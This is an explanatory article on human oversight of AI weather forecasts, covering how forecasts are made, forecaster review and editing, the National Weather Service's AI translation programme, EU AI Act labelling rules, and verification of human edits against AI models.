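# Human oversight of AI weather forecasts and its effect on user trust

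## How AI weather forecasts are made and what human oversight means

Weather forecasting starts with instruments that measure the atmosphere. A computer model projects these measurements forward in time, and a weather service turns the result into the numbers, symbols and warnings that people read. For decades, the models solved physical equations. Since 2025, several large services have also run machine-learning models, which produce forecasts from patterns in past weather data. Many services say that human forecasters will continue to check and explain the output. In *Exploring future forecasting* (2026), the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, describes its expert meteorologists as "indispensable".

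Human oversight of an AI weather forecast means that a trained meteorologist can check, change or stop it. Weather services often present this oversight as a reason to trust AI forecasts. They may well be right, but few researchers have tested this on weather forecasts, and much of the evidence comes from other fields. Some of the most confident claims come from the services and vendors themselves.

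### From observations to a phone app

Take one small forecast: tomorrow night's lowest temperature in a town at the bottom of a valley.

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, surface stations, radar and ocean instruments. The Met Office says its system processes more than 50 billion of them a day. These readings are scattered, but a model needs a value at every point of a grid, so a step called data assimilation combines them with a recent short forecast. The result, called the analysis, is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. It always contains errors, and these grow as the model runs. According to a BBC feature on forecasting, an error of 0.01°C in the starting data can lead to a drastically different result. Forecasting services therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an ensemble, and look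 at how much the results differ.

Numerical weather prediction uses a physics-based model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, moisture and energy move between them. The model calculates conditions in every box a short time ahead, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast, such as tomorrow night. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025), a traditional high-resolution forecast cycle takes several hours.

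An AI model usually starts from the same kind of analysis but does not solve those equations. As Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the model is trained to predict each past analysis from the one before it. In use, it takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next step. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps repeats this 60 times, and the whole run takes minutes.

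The score used to train a model affects what its forecasts look like. A common choice is the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)² over all points. Suppose that 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring valleys, and the data favour neither. A model that puts all the rain in one valley is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is penalised in both valleys, with 10 mm too much in one and 10 mm too little in the other, so its mean squared error is 100 on those days and 50 on average. A model that puts 5 mm in each valley is never exactly right, but its error is always 25. Training on this score therefore rewards smooth forecasts. The Royal Statistical Society's explainer describes this "double penalty" and a related bias towards winds that are too weak. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the European Centre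 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe, trained the single-forecast version of its AI model on mean squared error and the ensemble version on a probabilistic score.

AI forecasts also depend on physics-based ones. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, the existing AI ensemble performed worse if it started from the new system's data, so ECMWF had to fine-tune a new version of the AI model and launch both on the same day. In ERR News' *Weatherman*, Taimar Ala, who directs Estonia's Environmental Agency, says he expects that without classical prediction, machine-learning models would start making mistakes fairly quickly and eventually produce nonsense. This is his judgement, not an experimental result. The dependence may lessen, as the Met Office describes Google's WeatherNext 3 as taking in live satellite and observational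 feeds directly.

Neither kind of model resolves the valley town, because a grid box in a global model covers many kilometres and its temperature blends valley floor and hillside. Statistical correction, or post-processing, reduces this error by comparing old forecasts with local thermometer readings. In its simplest form it fits a line, corrected temperature = a + b × model temperature, and applies it to tonight's value. If the model gives 3°C, and similar nights have been two degrees colder than the model predicted, the corrected value is 1°C. The method removes recurring errors but can do little about an error with no precedent in the record.

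The Met Office says AI could improve several stages of forecasting, including quality control of observations, data assimilation, post-processing and products for particular users. A forecast can therefore use machine learning even if no AI model computed the weather, which makes it hard to say whether the forecast was "made by AI".

The corrected number can now go straight to the app. A forecaster can step in before or after it does by choosing which model to trust, changing the number, writing the accompanying text, or issuing a warning. At the Met Office, a team of senior meteorologists called the Expert Weather Hub advises on key updates to model output. Meteorologists there also draft nearly 300 text products, Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*, although the service has begun testing whether AI could do some of the drafting.

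### Which services run AI models

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025. The ensemble version, which ECMWF (2025) said would run alongside the physics-based system, followed on 1 July. Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026. In 2026, ECMWF planned the next upgrade of the physics-based system for the second quarter of 2027, so AIFS version 2 was probably still current in late 2026.

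In a release reposted by the blog GeoGarage (2025), ECMWF's Florian Pappenberger explained that "operational" means the system is openly available and has support around the clock. This definition does not require a forecaster to look at the output. Pappenberger added that users decide which of the centre's products suit them. The first operational version had a fault in its precipitation forecasts, which ECMWF corrected with a new release six months later.

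In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS produces a single global forecast. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI emulator of NOAA's physics-based global model, built by fine-tuning a Google model. AIGEFS produces an ensemble, and HGEFS combines that ensemble with the physics-based one. NOAA reported that HGEFS consistently outperformed both of its components in initial testing (WeatherNation, *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*). A spokesperson for the National Weather Service, the part of NOAA that issues public forecasts, said the AI models supplement the older ones and will not replace them, according to TechSpot. NOAA is still spending money on physics-based models, and in November 2026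 it launched a new one for short-term forecasts over North America (CIRES, *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut*, 2026).

The Met Office has moved more slowly. In *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, published in August 2026, it said that its current operational output used no solely AI models, though machine learning had long been part of its forecasting. Its scientists are assessing WeatherNext 3 in experimental sandboxes. The Royal Statistical Society wrote in 2025 that AIFS was already helping to produce "our daily weather forecasts". Both this and the Met Office's statement can be true, since an app in Britain may use ECMWF's data without going through the Met Office. The Met Office release also reports a survey in which about 80% of UK adults said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based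 forecasts, compared with about 40% for potential AI forecasts.

### Degrees of human involvement

Human involvement comes in degrees, and one test separates most of them: what do users receive if the person does nothing?

Under full automation, users receive the forecast as usual because nobody is there to intervene. ECMWF's AI ensemble produces 51 global forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*, and the output is openly available. An app that reads those files and shows a temperature for the valley town without a meteorologist checking it is fully automated, even though people designed and tested the model.

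With a human over the loop, a person monitors the forecast and can intervene, but users receive it even if that person does nothing. The Weather Company, a large US forecast provider, works this way. Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, report that AI does most of the routine work on the company's forecasts, while people improve them and provide "guard rails". A guard rail is a check, by a person or by software, that can stop or change a forecast before it reaches users.

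With a human in the loop, users receive nothing until a person approves or edits the output. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* sketches how severe weather warnings might work this way. A machine-learning system trained on an archive of past warnings would highlight possible hazards, and meteorologists would focus on those and decide whether to issue a warning. If nobody attended to a highlighted hazard, no warning would go out. The abstract describes research and a possible future, not a service already in use.

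At the far end, a person writes the forecast after consulting several sources of model output, which forecasters call guidance, and the AI model is one of them. The US National Hurricane Center did this for Hurricane Isaias in 2026. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, its forecasters kept their predictions close to a Google DeepMind model and forecast a Category 2 hurricane from the first advisory. At the time, many physics-based models were producing inconsistent forecasts and generally showed a weaker storm. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can change wildly between runs and that specialists use their judgement to decide which to trust and how to blend them (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

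The hurricane advisory is clearly a mixed forecast, meaning that both an AI model and a forecaster contributed to it. An over-the-loop system produces mixed forecasts only when someone steps in. A service could truthfully say that meteorologists oversee its app even if no one had changed most of the numbers in it.

### What trust means

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a forecast when an error would have consequences for them. Bostrom and colleagues start from a slightly narrower definition from risk research, in which trust means making oneself vulnerable to another party because one judges its intentions or values to be like one's own. Confidence is the belief, based on experience or evidence, that things will turn out as expected. A sailor may have confidence in an app because its wind forecasts have been right all summer, and may trust the national weather service because she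 thinks its forecasters want her to get home safely.

The distinction between trust and confidence is hard to measure. Bostrom and colleagues note that the two are so strongly associated in the data that some researchers doubt anyone can separate them, and they cite the risk researcher Michael Siegrist, who thinks "trust" is the wrong word for reliance on modern technology. The distinction still matters for oversight because a human reviewer could affect either one. A reviewer might raise confidence by improving the forecasts, or raise trust simply by being a person whose motives users think they understand, even if the forecasts don't improve.

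Trustworthiness means the qualities that, in a particular user's judgement, would justify trust. In the risk research that Bostrom and colleagues review, those qualities are usually competence, honesty and care for the people affected by a decision. Researchers at NSF NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, insist that trustworthiness is a judgement by users, not a property of the AI. For example, they say, a forecaster under time pressure may apply quite different criteria from a policymaker reading long-term flood projections. Governments and standards bodies instead tend to list criteria that a system must meet. Bostrom and colleagues say that reconciling the two views is a work in progress.

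Reliance means acting on a forecast, which users may do even when they say they distrust it. A grower who tells a pollster that he distrusts AI forecasts but covers his seedlings whenever one predicts frost is relying on them.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the quality of the forecast. Over-trust is more trust than the forecast deserves, and under-trust is less. Calibration is easier to check for weather than for most subjects because forecasts can be compared with later measurements. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that performance only partly determines trust, because trust is also a feeling, and feelings carry over from one situation to another.

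Two common departures from calibration are algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is as good or better. Automation bias is the acceptance of automated output without enough checking. These are opposite errors, but both can occur in the same forecasting chain. For example, a service may have a forecaster sign its AI forecasts because readers reject unsigned ones, and after signing many in a shift, the forecaster may stop checking them.

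### Three questions

Claims about oversight and trust tend to conflate whether review improves the forecast, whether users know that review happens, and whether knowing about it changes their trust.

Bostrom and colleagues write that many of The Weather Company's users presumably do not know about the humans over the loop, and that their trust more plausibly comes from long familiarity with the brand. They also write that the presence of those humans seems to give users more trust. Both statements can be true if people make the forecasts better, or if users respond to the videos, alerts and phone calls in which they do meet a meteorologist. But Bostrom and colleagues report no measurement of either effect, and one of them worked for the company. Statements from weather services also lack such evidence. In BBC's *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, Met Office meteorologist Aidan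 McGivern offers the plausible opinion that it is important for people to have presenters they trust.

The valley town shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that on clear, still nights a forecaster lowers the corrected 1°C to −1°C, and that thermometer readings usually match her figure. Her review then improves the forecast. The app displays only the number, so its users don't know she exists, but they have come to trust the app because it predicts frost well. The service then adds a disclosure label, a line stating that a meteorologist checked the forecast, and nobody's trust changes.

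Now suppose a different forecaster approves every number unread, under the same label. Gardeners who were wary of AI see the label and begin to leave their plants uncovered whenever the app forecasts a low above zero. Knowing about the review raises their trust, even though it adds nothing to the forecast, and their plants would freeze the first time the model missed a frost by two degrees. A survey that measured only the rise in trust would make the label look like a success.

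## How forecasters review, correct and sign off automated forecasts

Forecasters review a forecast through several checks, each of which catches a different kind of error. The Met Office describes most of these checks on its website but doesn't say how long they take, so readers can only estimate the time from the number of forecasts and how often the models update.

### A shift at the forecast desk

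The forecaster responsible for the valley town starts work in the afternoon. The latest model run, after statistical correction, gives a low of 1°C for tonight.

A forecaster begins by comparing the model with observations. Suppose the model predicted a sunny afternoon but the satellite picture shows cloud. The Met Office's public page *What do meteorologists do?* gives a similar example. The extra cloud keeps the day cooler, so the night may turn colder than the model predicted, and that can decide whether fog forms. If fog forms, the next morning's sunshine clears the fog instead of warming the air, so the forecast temperatures for that day are wrong too. This comparison catches forecasts that have already begun to go wrong. It is quick for one town, but she has to repeat it as new readings arrive. It also helps only with the near future, because there are no observations yet to compare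 with a forecast for next week.

For later days, Met Office meteorologists compare their own model with those of ECMWF, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and the German weather service. They also check how widely an ensemble's forecasts spread and whether a model's forecast holds steady from one run to the next. By comparing models, forecasters can spot one that puts a storm in a different place from all the others, but not an error that all the models share. AI models probably make shared errors more of a problem, since most of them depend on physics-based systems for their data. Agreement between an AI model and a physics-based one is then weaker evidence than agreement between models that different teams built independently. Forecasters also need time to read each new model's output.

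After comparing the models, a forecaster can choose one or blend them. The simplest blend is a weighted average. If one model gives a low of 1°C and another −3°C, and she gives the first three times the weight, the result is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0°C. Averaging works well when the models differ by small random errors, but badly when they disagree about what will happen. If one model has cloud over the valley all night and the other has clear skies, the low will probably be close to 1°C or −3°C, and 0°C describes a night neither model predicts. A forecaster who sees why they differ can pick one and mention the other as a possibility. The Met Office says its meteorologists sometimes do this, with estimated probabilities for each scenario.

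The forecaster then edits the numbers. The night looks clear and still, so she lowers the town's forecast temperature to −1°C. For borderline cases, Met Office forecasters also use simple equations, older than modern computer models, that start from the current temperature and humidity and help show whether fog will form, or whether precipitation will fall as rain, sleet or snow. Such edits can correct local errors. The equations are quick to apply, but there are many towns. At two minutes per town, a forecaster would get through 240 in eight hours if she did nothing else. If the model ran every six hours, new output would arrive before she finished.

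Her figure also has to be consistent with those of neighbouring forecasters. In the United States, each local office of the National Weather Service covers its own warning area, and Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, mention boundaries that cut through counties. If her office forecasts −1°C and the next office leaves its half of the valley at 1°C, readers see the frost stop at an administrative line. She can catch this by looking at the whole map, where she can also spot her own slips, such as typing −11 for −1. Settling a difference takes a message or a call and uses two forecasters' time.

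A forecaster may also have to decide whether a spring frost calls for a warning, weighing the chance of frost and the damage it would do against the harm of a false alarm. Met Office meteorologists brief local authorities and emergency responders on the likely impact of severe weather, and these conversations could reveal risks that no weather model includes, such as people camping at a festival beside a rising river. Time matters more for warnings than for anything else in the shift, because each minute the forecaster spends deciding leaves people less time to act.

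The hazard-highlighting software that Ramsdale envisages could save some of that time by freeing forecasters from part of the work of generating products. But a system trained on past warnings could miss any kind of event that forecasters tended to miss, and forecasters who concentrate on highlighted hazards would have less reason to look elsewhere. Ramsdale does say that human intervention and intuition remain vital because forecast data are imperfect.

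Last, the forecaster writes the explanation. Writing it gives her a chance to notice that the words and numbers don't match, or that she can't give a reason for one of her edits. Some specialist work takes much longer than writing a short explanation. Government Transformation's *Case study* describes a Met Office AI prototype that took under five minutes to do a task that generally takes an expert meteorologist between a few hours and a day. Its accuracy was between 52% and 62%. If that means the share of items it got right, a reviewer would have to check every item and correct four or five in every ten, which could use up much of the time saved in drafting.

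### Which forecasts a person looks at

Forecasters cannot review, correct and sign off every forecast in an app. An app that covers 10,000 places hour by hour for a week shows 1.68 million temperatures, and each new model run replaces them. Forecasters can correct the model output centrally, monitor it for problems, or check a few important places, but most of the numbers will reach users without anyone having checked them individually. Severe-weather warnings are far fewer and a mistake in one is much more serious, so a person normally decides whether to issue them.

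Weather services also assign forecasters to work with particular customers. The Met Office has forecasters working directly with the UK's air traffic control service, with National Highways and at defence stations around the world. Airport staff may therefore be able to ask a meteorologist about fog, while a driver nearby has only a symbol on a phone.

The Weather Company markets its largely automated, "human-over-the-loop" service on a page titled *The human intelligence behind the forecast*. It says AI provides scale and speed, while more than 100 meteorologists in the US, the UK, Korea and Japan provide judgement and quality control, working alongside the models "rather than after they run". The company says rival human-in-the-loop processes are slow and can cause critical delays. It also claims that its forecasters' oversight is necessary to "ensure every forecast is actionable and accurate".

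This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for accuracy, delays or how often forecasters step in. The staffing gives some idea of what they can do. If 100 people each work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, about 24 are on duty at any moment to cover the whole world, before allowing for holidays. Twenty-four people can watch a hurricane, fix a model that has gone wrong over Texas and write to business customers. They cannot check every forecast, so "every" must mean that someone could intervene, or that a general correction reaches all the forecasts it affects.

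### The National Weather Service's translation programme

The National Weather Service's AI translation programme is an unusually detailed example of a weather service moving from human review towards automation, although the AI translates forecasts rather than computing them. Most public information about the programme comes from Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, who include agency staff and a contributor from LILT, the company that supplies the software.

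Nearly 69 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, but weather warnings are still mainly in English. From 2014, bilingual forecasters across the agency formed volunteer teams to translate on top of their normal duties. The teams depended on who was available, and wording varied between offices. When the agency set up the AI programme in 2021, it had three aims: to speed up the work of bilingual staff, to replace local efforts with one national system, and to automate translation fully, with no reviewer, for offices without bilingual staff.

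After testing a Google model, the agency ran a nine-month pilot with LILT at its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which had been translating weather products for more than 30 years. It trained LILT's model on matching English and Spanish hurricane products from the 2017 to 2020 seasons. The software drafted a Spanish version of each new product, and a forecaster reviewed and corrected it. Whenever the forecaster changed a word, the model reworked the rest of the sentence. Second reviewers then refined the text and marked each sentence as reviewed, which stored it in the system's memory. If exactly the same English sentence came up again, the system inserted the stored translation, so forecasters could concentrate on new sentences.

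The finished translation then went back to the agency's own system, where forecasters had one hour to review and edit it before the system sent it out automatically. The pilot therefore seems to have used two kinds of oversight that people usually contrast. Forecasters were in the loop while they worked through the draft, because the translation could not be finished without them. They were over the loop at the final check, if the system sent the text out after an hour even when nobody had opened it.

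Automated translation saved a lot of time. A Tropical Weather Outlook, which describes where storms may form, took 10 to 30 minutes to translate by hand, but only 2 to 5 minutes in 2022 and 2 to 3 in 2023. The time for a public advisory on an active storm fell from 45–60 minutes to 10–15, and then to 5–7. These before-and-after times come from one very experienced office, and an office with less practice might not match them. Still, they show that a person can review each product in a few minutes when most of the text repeats.

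LILT's own quality score also rose. It was an estimated 65% before the model had adapted, 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. The score measures how closely the model's predicted words match people's edits. It is a good guide to how much work is left for the editor, but it is less reliable for judging quality because it also rises when a tired editor accepts the model's suggestions without reading them closely.

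The San Juan archive also shows that translations can still contain problems after people have worked on them. When LILT's linguists prepared it for a national Spanish model, they removed more than 9,000 instances of unwanted model behaviour, such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms, across about 44,000 sentences. Many came from small human errors or changes in the office's preferences. Others were errors only outside Puerto Rico. San Juan's forecasters had always used *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but when the agency asked bilingual staff of different backgrounds, some, including Cubans and Mexicans, didn't recognise the word. The national model uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica* instead. Even careful review in San Juan would not have caught this, because the word was correct to the reviewers there.

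The agency then added other languages, including Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, and opened an experimental public website in October 2023. By June 2025, 30 local offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part. Professional translators and bilingual meteorologists still correct a planned selection of texts every month, and the model learns from their corrections. But to keep up with urgent warnings, the system can also send a text straight to a tool called Instant Translate, which translates it without human oversight.

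A warning in English is the product most likely to have had a forecaster's full attention, but its translation is among the products most likely to go out unreviewed, because there is no time to check it. This is easy to defend, since many readers would otherwise get no translation at all, particularly where the local office has no bilingual staff. However, readers can't tell from the severity of the weather how much human checking the text has had.

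LILT's score is based on an editor's changes, so it is unavailable for these translations, which no one edits. The agency uses back translation instead. A separate model translates the Spanish or French back into English, and software compares the result with the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give the example of "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish machine translation was identical to the preferred human one, but it came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and scored under 7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which anything below 15 counts as bad. The French version differed from the human one and came back as "Tropical weather forecast". On COMET, which compares meaning and runs up to 1, the French scored 0.94 and the Spanish only 0.72.

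The example is deliberately short, and Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that BLEU is known to work poorly on short texts. Even so, it shows why such a score is more useful to staff for finding translations that need checking than for deciding which are safe to publish. Readers can also rate each translation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the agency sends those rated thumbs-down to human reviewers. That review can improve later warnings, but it happens only after someone has read the bad translation.

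Each translation carries a disclaimer in the reader's language that a translation program processed the text automatically, that there may be omissions and errors, and that "the English text is always the authorized version." The disclaimer is honest, and its mention of omissions is useful because a translation can leave something out and still read smoothly. But it protects readers less well, because the people who most need the translation are the least able to check it against the English. It also does not mention whether a forecaster has reviewed the text, or that bilingual forecasters helped to train the model. Researchers have started to study how the public responds to AI translations.

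Errors can also enter after an agency publishes a message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a message on Facebook with the correct Spanish term for "storm surge", *marejada ciclónica*. Facebook automatically translated the term for English speakers as "cyclonic dizziness".

### A map with invented towns

In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the stronger gusts, but neither town exists. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency had confirmed to the Washington Post that the errors came from generative AI. A spokeswoman said a local office had used AI to create the base map for the forecast.

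The agency has not explained how the map was reviewed. Either nobody checked the place names, or somebody did and missed the errors. The fault was in the background picture, and nothing suggests that the wind forecast was wrong. Most of the checks in a forecaster's shift would therefore have missed it, since comparing the wind figures with the models would have shown nothing wrong. Someone who knew the area and read the whole map would have seen the problem at once, and one would expect the local office to have such a person.

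The spokeswoman said the office had corrected the map quickly. Mellen reports that the map was part of Saturday's forecast and that a post containing it was removed on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* adds that the replacement also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors. There may have been an earlier case. A November post from the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, contained the Google Gemini logo and misspelled place names, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

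At the time, the agency said that it did not commonly use AI in material for the public, but did not prohibit it. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told the newspaper that the agency's policy is to label experimental products and that he thought leaving the label off was "just an oversight". Hundreds of employees had left in the previous year, which probably made checking harder, although nobody has shown that short staffing caused this error. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, feared that invented towns would damage public trust, but doubted that the agency would use generative AI when the weather was dangerous. He was talking about graphics like the Missoula map, but the translation programme already uses AI for text without a reviewer in urgent cases.

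### What users are told

Weather services mostly describe human review in general terms. On a page for the public, the Met Office explains that meteorologists review the models' predictions and adjust them as needed. Readers who find the page still can't tell from it whether anyone reviewed the forecast on their phone.

The Met Office's statements about the future are vaguer. In *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, it says that meteorologists "will likely continue" to assess model output, its biases and its corrections, and that it is training staff in data science and AI to do this. It also predicts that its expertise will make forecasts more credible and authoritative to users, but offers no measurement to support this. The head of AI at the Met Office told Tech Monitor that expert human forecasters "will remain central", though their roles may evolve. None of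 these statements commits the Met Office to having a person approve any particular product.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this exemption. The amendments gave some existing systems extra time to add machine-readable marks, but did not delay the duty to label text.

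Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, a meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated message on social media warning people about a storm and suggesting precautions must label it unless someone has reviewed it. AI-generated safety warnings are exempt if a public official approves them before they go out, under the responsibility of the civil protection agency. AI-supported translations of human-written articles are also exempt if a person has reviewed the translation. By the same reasoning, a European service could publish translations like San Juan's without a label, but would have to label the output of a tool like Instant Translate.

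Under the Commission's fairly strict standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content isn't enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the person has signed off, the exemption from labelling no longer applies. A warning would also need a label if it went out only because a review window had expired, or if it came from a forecaster who approved everything unread, though outsiders would find it very hard to tell her approvals from careful ones.

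These rules cover text, so they clearly apply to a written storm message. It is less clear whether they apply to a temperature shown alone in an app, where most people see AI forecasts.

According to the European Commission's introductory web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the disclosure duties should help people calibrate their trust in AI. They can only partly do this for weather messages. A label warns readers about unreviewed AI text, but reviewed AI text needs no label, so readers can't distinguish it from text that a forecaster wrote alone. The law doesn't require anyone to tell them that a review took place. The Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, but it accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to put them.

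## Whether human correction improves the forecast

A forecaster who reviews a forecast as carefully as the European Commission asks can still make it worse. To find out whether her changes help, a weather service has to keep both the model's forecast and hers, and compare them with what happened. If the model forecast 1°C for the valley town, she issued −1°C and the night reached −2°C, her change cut the error from three degrees to one. One good night is little evidence, so services average the errors over many forecasts.

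### How to score an edit

A skill score turns those averages into a single number:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the edited forecast ÷ mean squared error of the unedited guidance)

Perfect edited forecasts score 1. Edits that make no difference on average score 0, and harmful ones score below 0.

In an invented record of 100 days, editing raises the squared error slightly on 95 ordinary days, from 4.0 to 4.1, and cuts it from 36 to 25 on 5 severe days. The average squared error is (95 × 4.0 + 5 × 36) ÷ 100 = 5.60 for the guidance and (95 × 4.1 + 5 × 25) ÷ 100, or about 5.15, for the edited forecast. The skill is therefore about 0.08, which means the forecaster reduced the average squared error by about 8% even though she made the forecast worse on 95 of the 100 days.

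Much of that 8% comes from squaring the errors, which gives large ones more weight. If the guidance was wrong by exactly two degrees on each ordinary day and six on each severe day, and the service averaged the unsquared errors instead, the same edits would score only about 0.01. The result also depends on the climate. Her edits remove as much squared error on one severe day as they add on 110 ordinary days, so the same habits would make the average worse in a place with one severe day in 200. She would do best to leave the ordinary days alone, which would raise the skill to about 0.10, but she would need to know in advance which days those were.

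The measured benefit of human correction depends at least as much on which guidance the forecaster is compared with as on which score is used. Forecasters can beat a raw model fairly easily, since even simple statistical correction would do so. They also usually issue their forecasts a few hours after the model run, so part of their advantage may come from having newer observations.

### Rain and temperature before AI models

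The Weather Prediction Center, a national forecasting office within the US National Weather Service, has compared its forecasters with models for decades. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) reports results up to 2012. These results are dated because they show what people added to the physics-based models of that period, but few later studies of human edits are as detailed.

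The center scores rain forecasts with the threat score, which is hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms). A hit is a place where both the forecast and the actual rainfall passed some threshold. Places correctly forecast to stay below it don't count, so nobody can score well by predicting no heavy rain anywhere.

In first-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than two American physics-based models over two decades, and 5–15% higher than ECMWF's single forecast between 2008 and 2012. The models also improved over time. The score of one of the American models, the Global Forecast System (GFS), rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Novak and colleagues calculated that, at its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would need about another 13 years to reach the score that forecasters already had.

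The forecasters' advantage disappeared against a better benchmark, the center's automated product. It blended several models, corrected their known biases and added local detail from rainfall maps, and it was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012 its scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters', and it did about as well as they did for three inches, which the study used to represent a dangerous storm.

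Temperature forecasts gave a similar result. The forecasters beat a standard statistical correction of the GFS by 4–5%. They issued their forecasts four hours before the corrected version came out, so newer data can't explain the gain. But for days five to seven, the bias-corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble beat the forecasters. Novak and colleagues, who worked at the same center as the forecasters, wrote that the results raised the question of "whether human-generated forecast superiority has ended."

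Novak and colleagues also sorted the temperature edits by size. Small changes were common and improved on the statistical correction by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, usually went in the right direction, and brought improvements of around 15%. This suggests that forecasters could often recognise when the automated number was badly wrong. It doesn't show that they could do so with the best guidance, because the study made this comparison only with the weaker statistical correction.

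None of this evidence shows how forecasters compare with AI models. The Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification* page labels its yearly comparison of forecasters and model guidance "1993–2016", and weather services began running AI forecasts well after that period.

### Hurricane forecasts against an AI model

Hurricane forecasting offers a much more recent comparison. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. In March 2026 it published its annual check of the official forecasts, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

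The center measures skill as 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error. For a storm's track, the error is the distance between its predicted and actual positions. The baseline is a simple model that uses only past storms and the present storm's motion. Because the score measures improvement over this baseline, finding out what forecasters added requires comparing their score with those of the models they consulted. A small difference in skill can correspond to a large relative difference in error. If a model has 75% skill and the official forecast has 70%, their errors are 25% and 30% of the baseline error, so the official error is a fifth larger than the model's.

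In the Atlantic in 2025, official storm track forecasts were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. The forecasters beat even the usually reliable automated blends of several models, but the average of Google DeepMind's AI ensemble was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern North Pacific, the forecasters set accuracy records at most lead times, but the DeepMind model still beat them from two to five days ahead. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the DeepMind model wasn't available early in the season.

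The DeepMind model was one of several kinds of guidance behind the official forecast, so the figures don't show the effect of a forecaster editing the AI track. They do show that copying the AI track would often have been more accurate, though nobody could have known that beforehand in 2025. During Hurricane Melissa, for example, steering winds were weak and model forecasts differed widely. NOAA reported that the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles, and that over the whole storm the official track was more accurate than nearly every model's. DeepMind's track was about as accurate as the official one, or slightly better. A forecaster who had picked one model at random would probably have done much worse.

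By 2026, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center had a season of evidence in favour of DeepMind's model, and they kept their forecasts for Hurricane Isaias close to the model's. Overall, their forecasts were still less accurate than the model's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, in which the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September.

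Some of that gap may be deliberate. Forecasters prefer to change a forecast gradually, even when a model swings between runs, because officials may be deciding whether to evacuate a coast. According to Local 10, the center knows it gives up some accuracy this way. During Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, the DeepMind model had clearly smaller track errors overall but shifted erratically before settling. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it closed in on the actual track sooner.

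Steadiness probably helps emergency managers, but Franklin's averages can't show how much accuracy forecasters gave up for it on purpose and how much they lost by mistake. Software could also make forecasts steadier by averaging a model's last few runs, so a service would have to compare its forecasters' predictions with that smoothed version to find out what the forecasters add.

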